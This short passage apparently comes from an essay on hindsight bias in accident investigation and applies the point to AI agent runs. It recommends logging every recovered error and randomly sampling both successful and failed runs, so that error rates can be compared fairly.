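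Investigators also know the outcome. They can identify the red lights that an officer should have acted on, but they have no record of how often officers on other nights saw an unexpected light that meant nothing. Without that record, they can't easily tell how strong a warning the lights were at the time. The same problem arises when someone finds a repaired refund mistake in a trace after a commission payment has gone wrong.

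Accident reports leave out cases where nothing seemed to go wrong. The study of Google's memory errors avoided this problem by counting corrected errors on machines that never failed as well as on those that did. People who run agents could do the same by logging every recovered error, checking a random sample of finished results, and comparing how often results are wrong in runs with and without a recovered error. The sample has to include runs that seemed to go well, or it will have the same gap.
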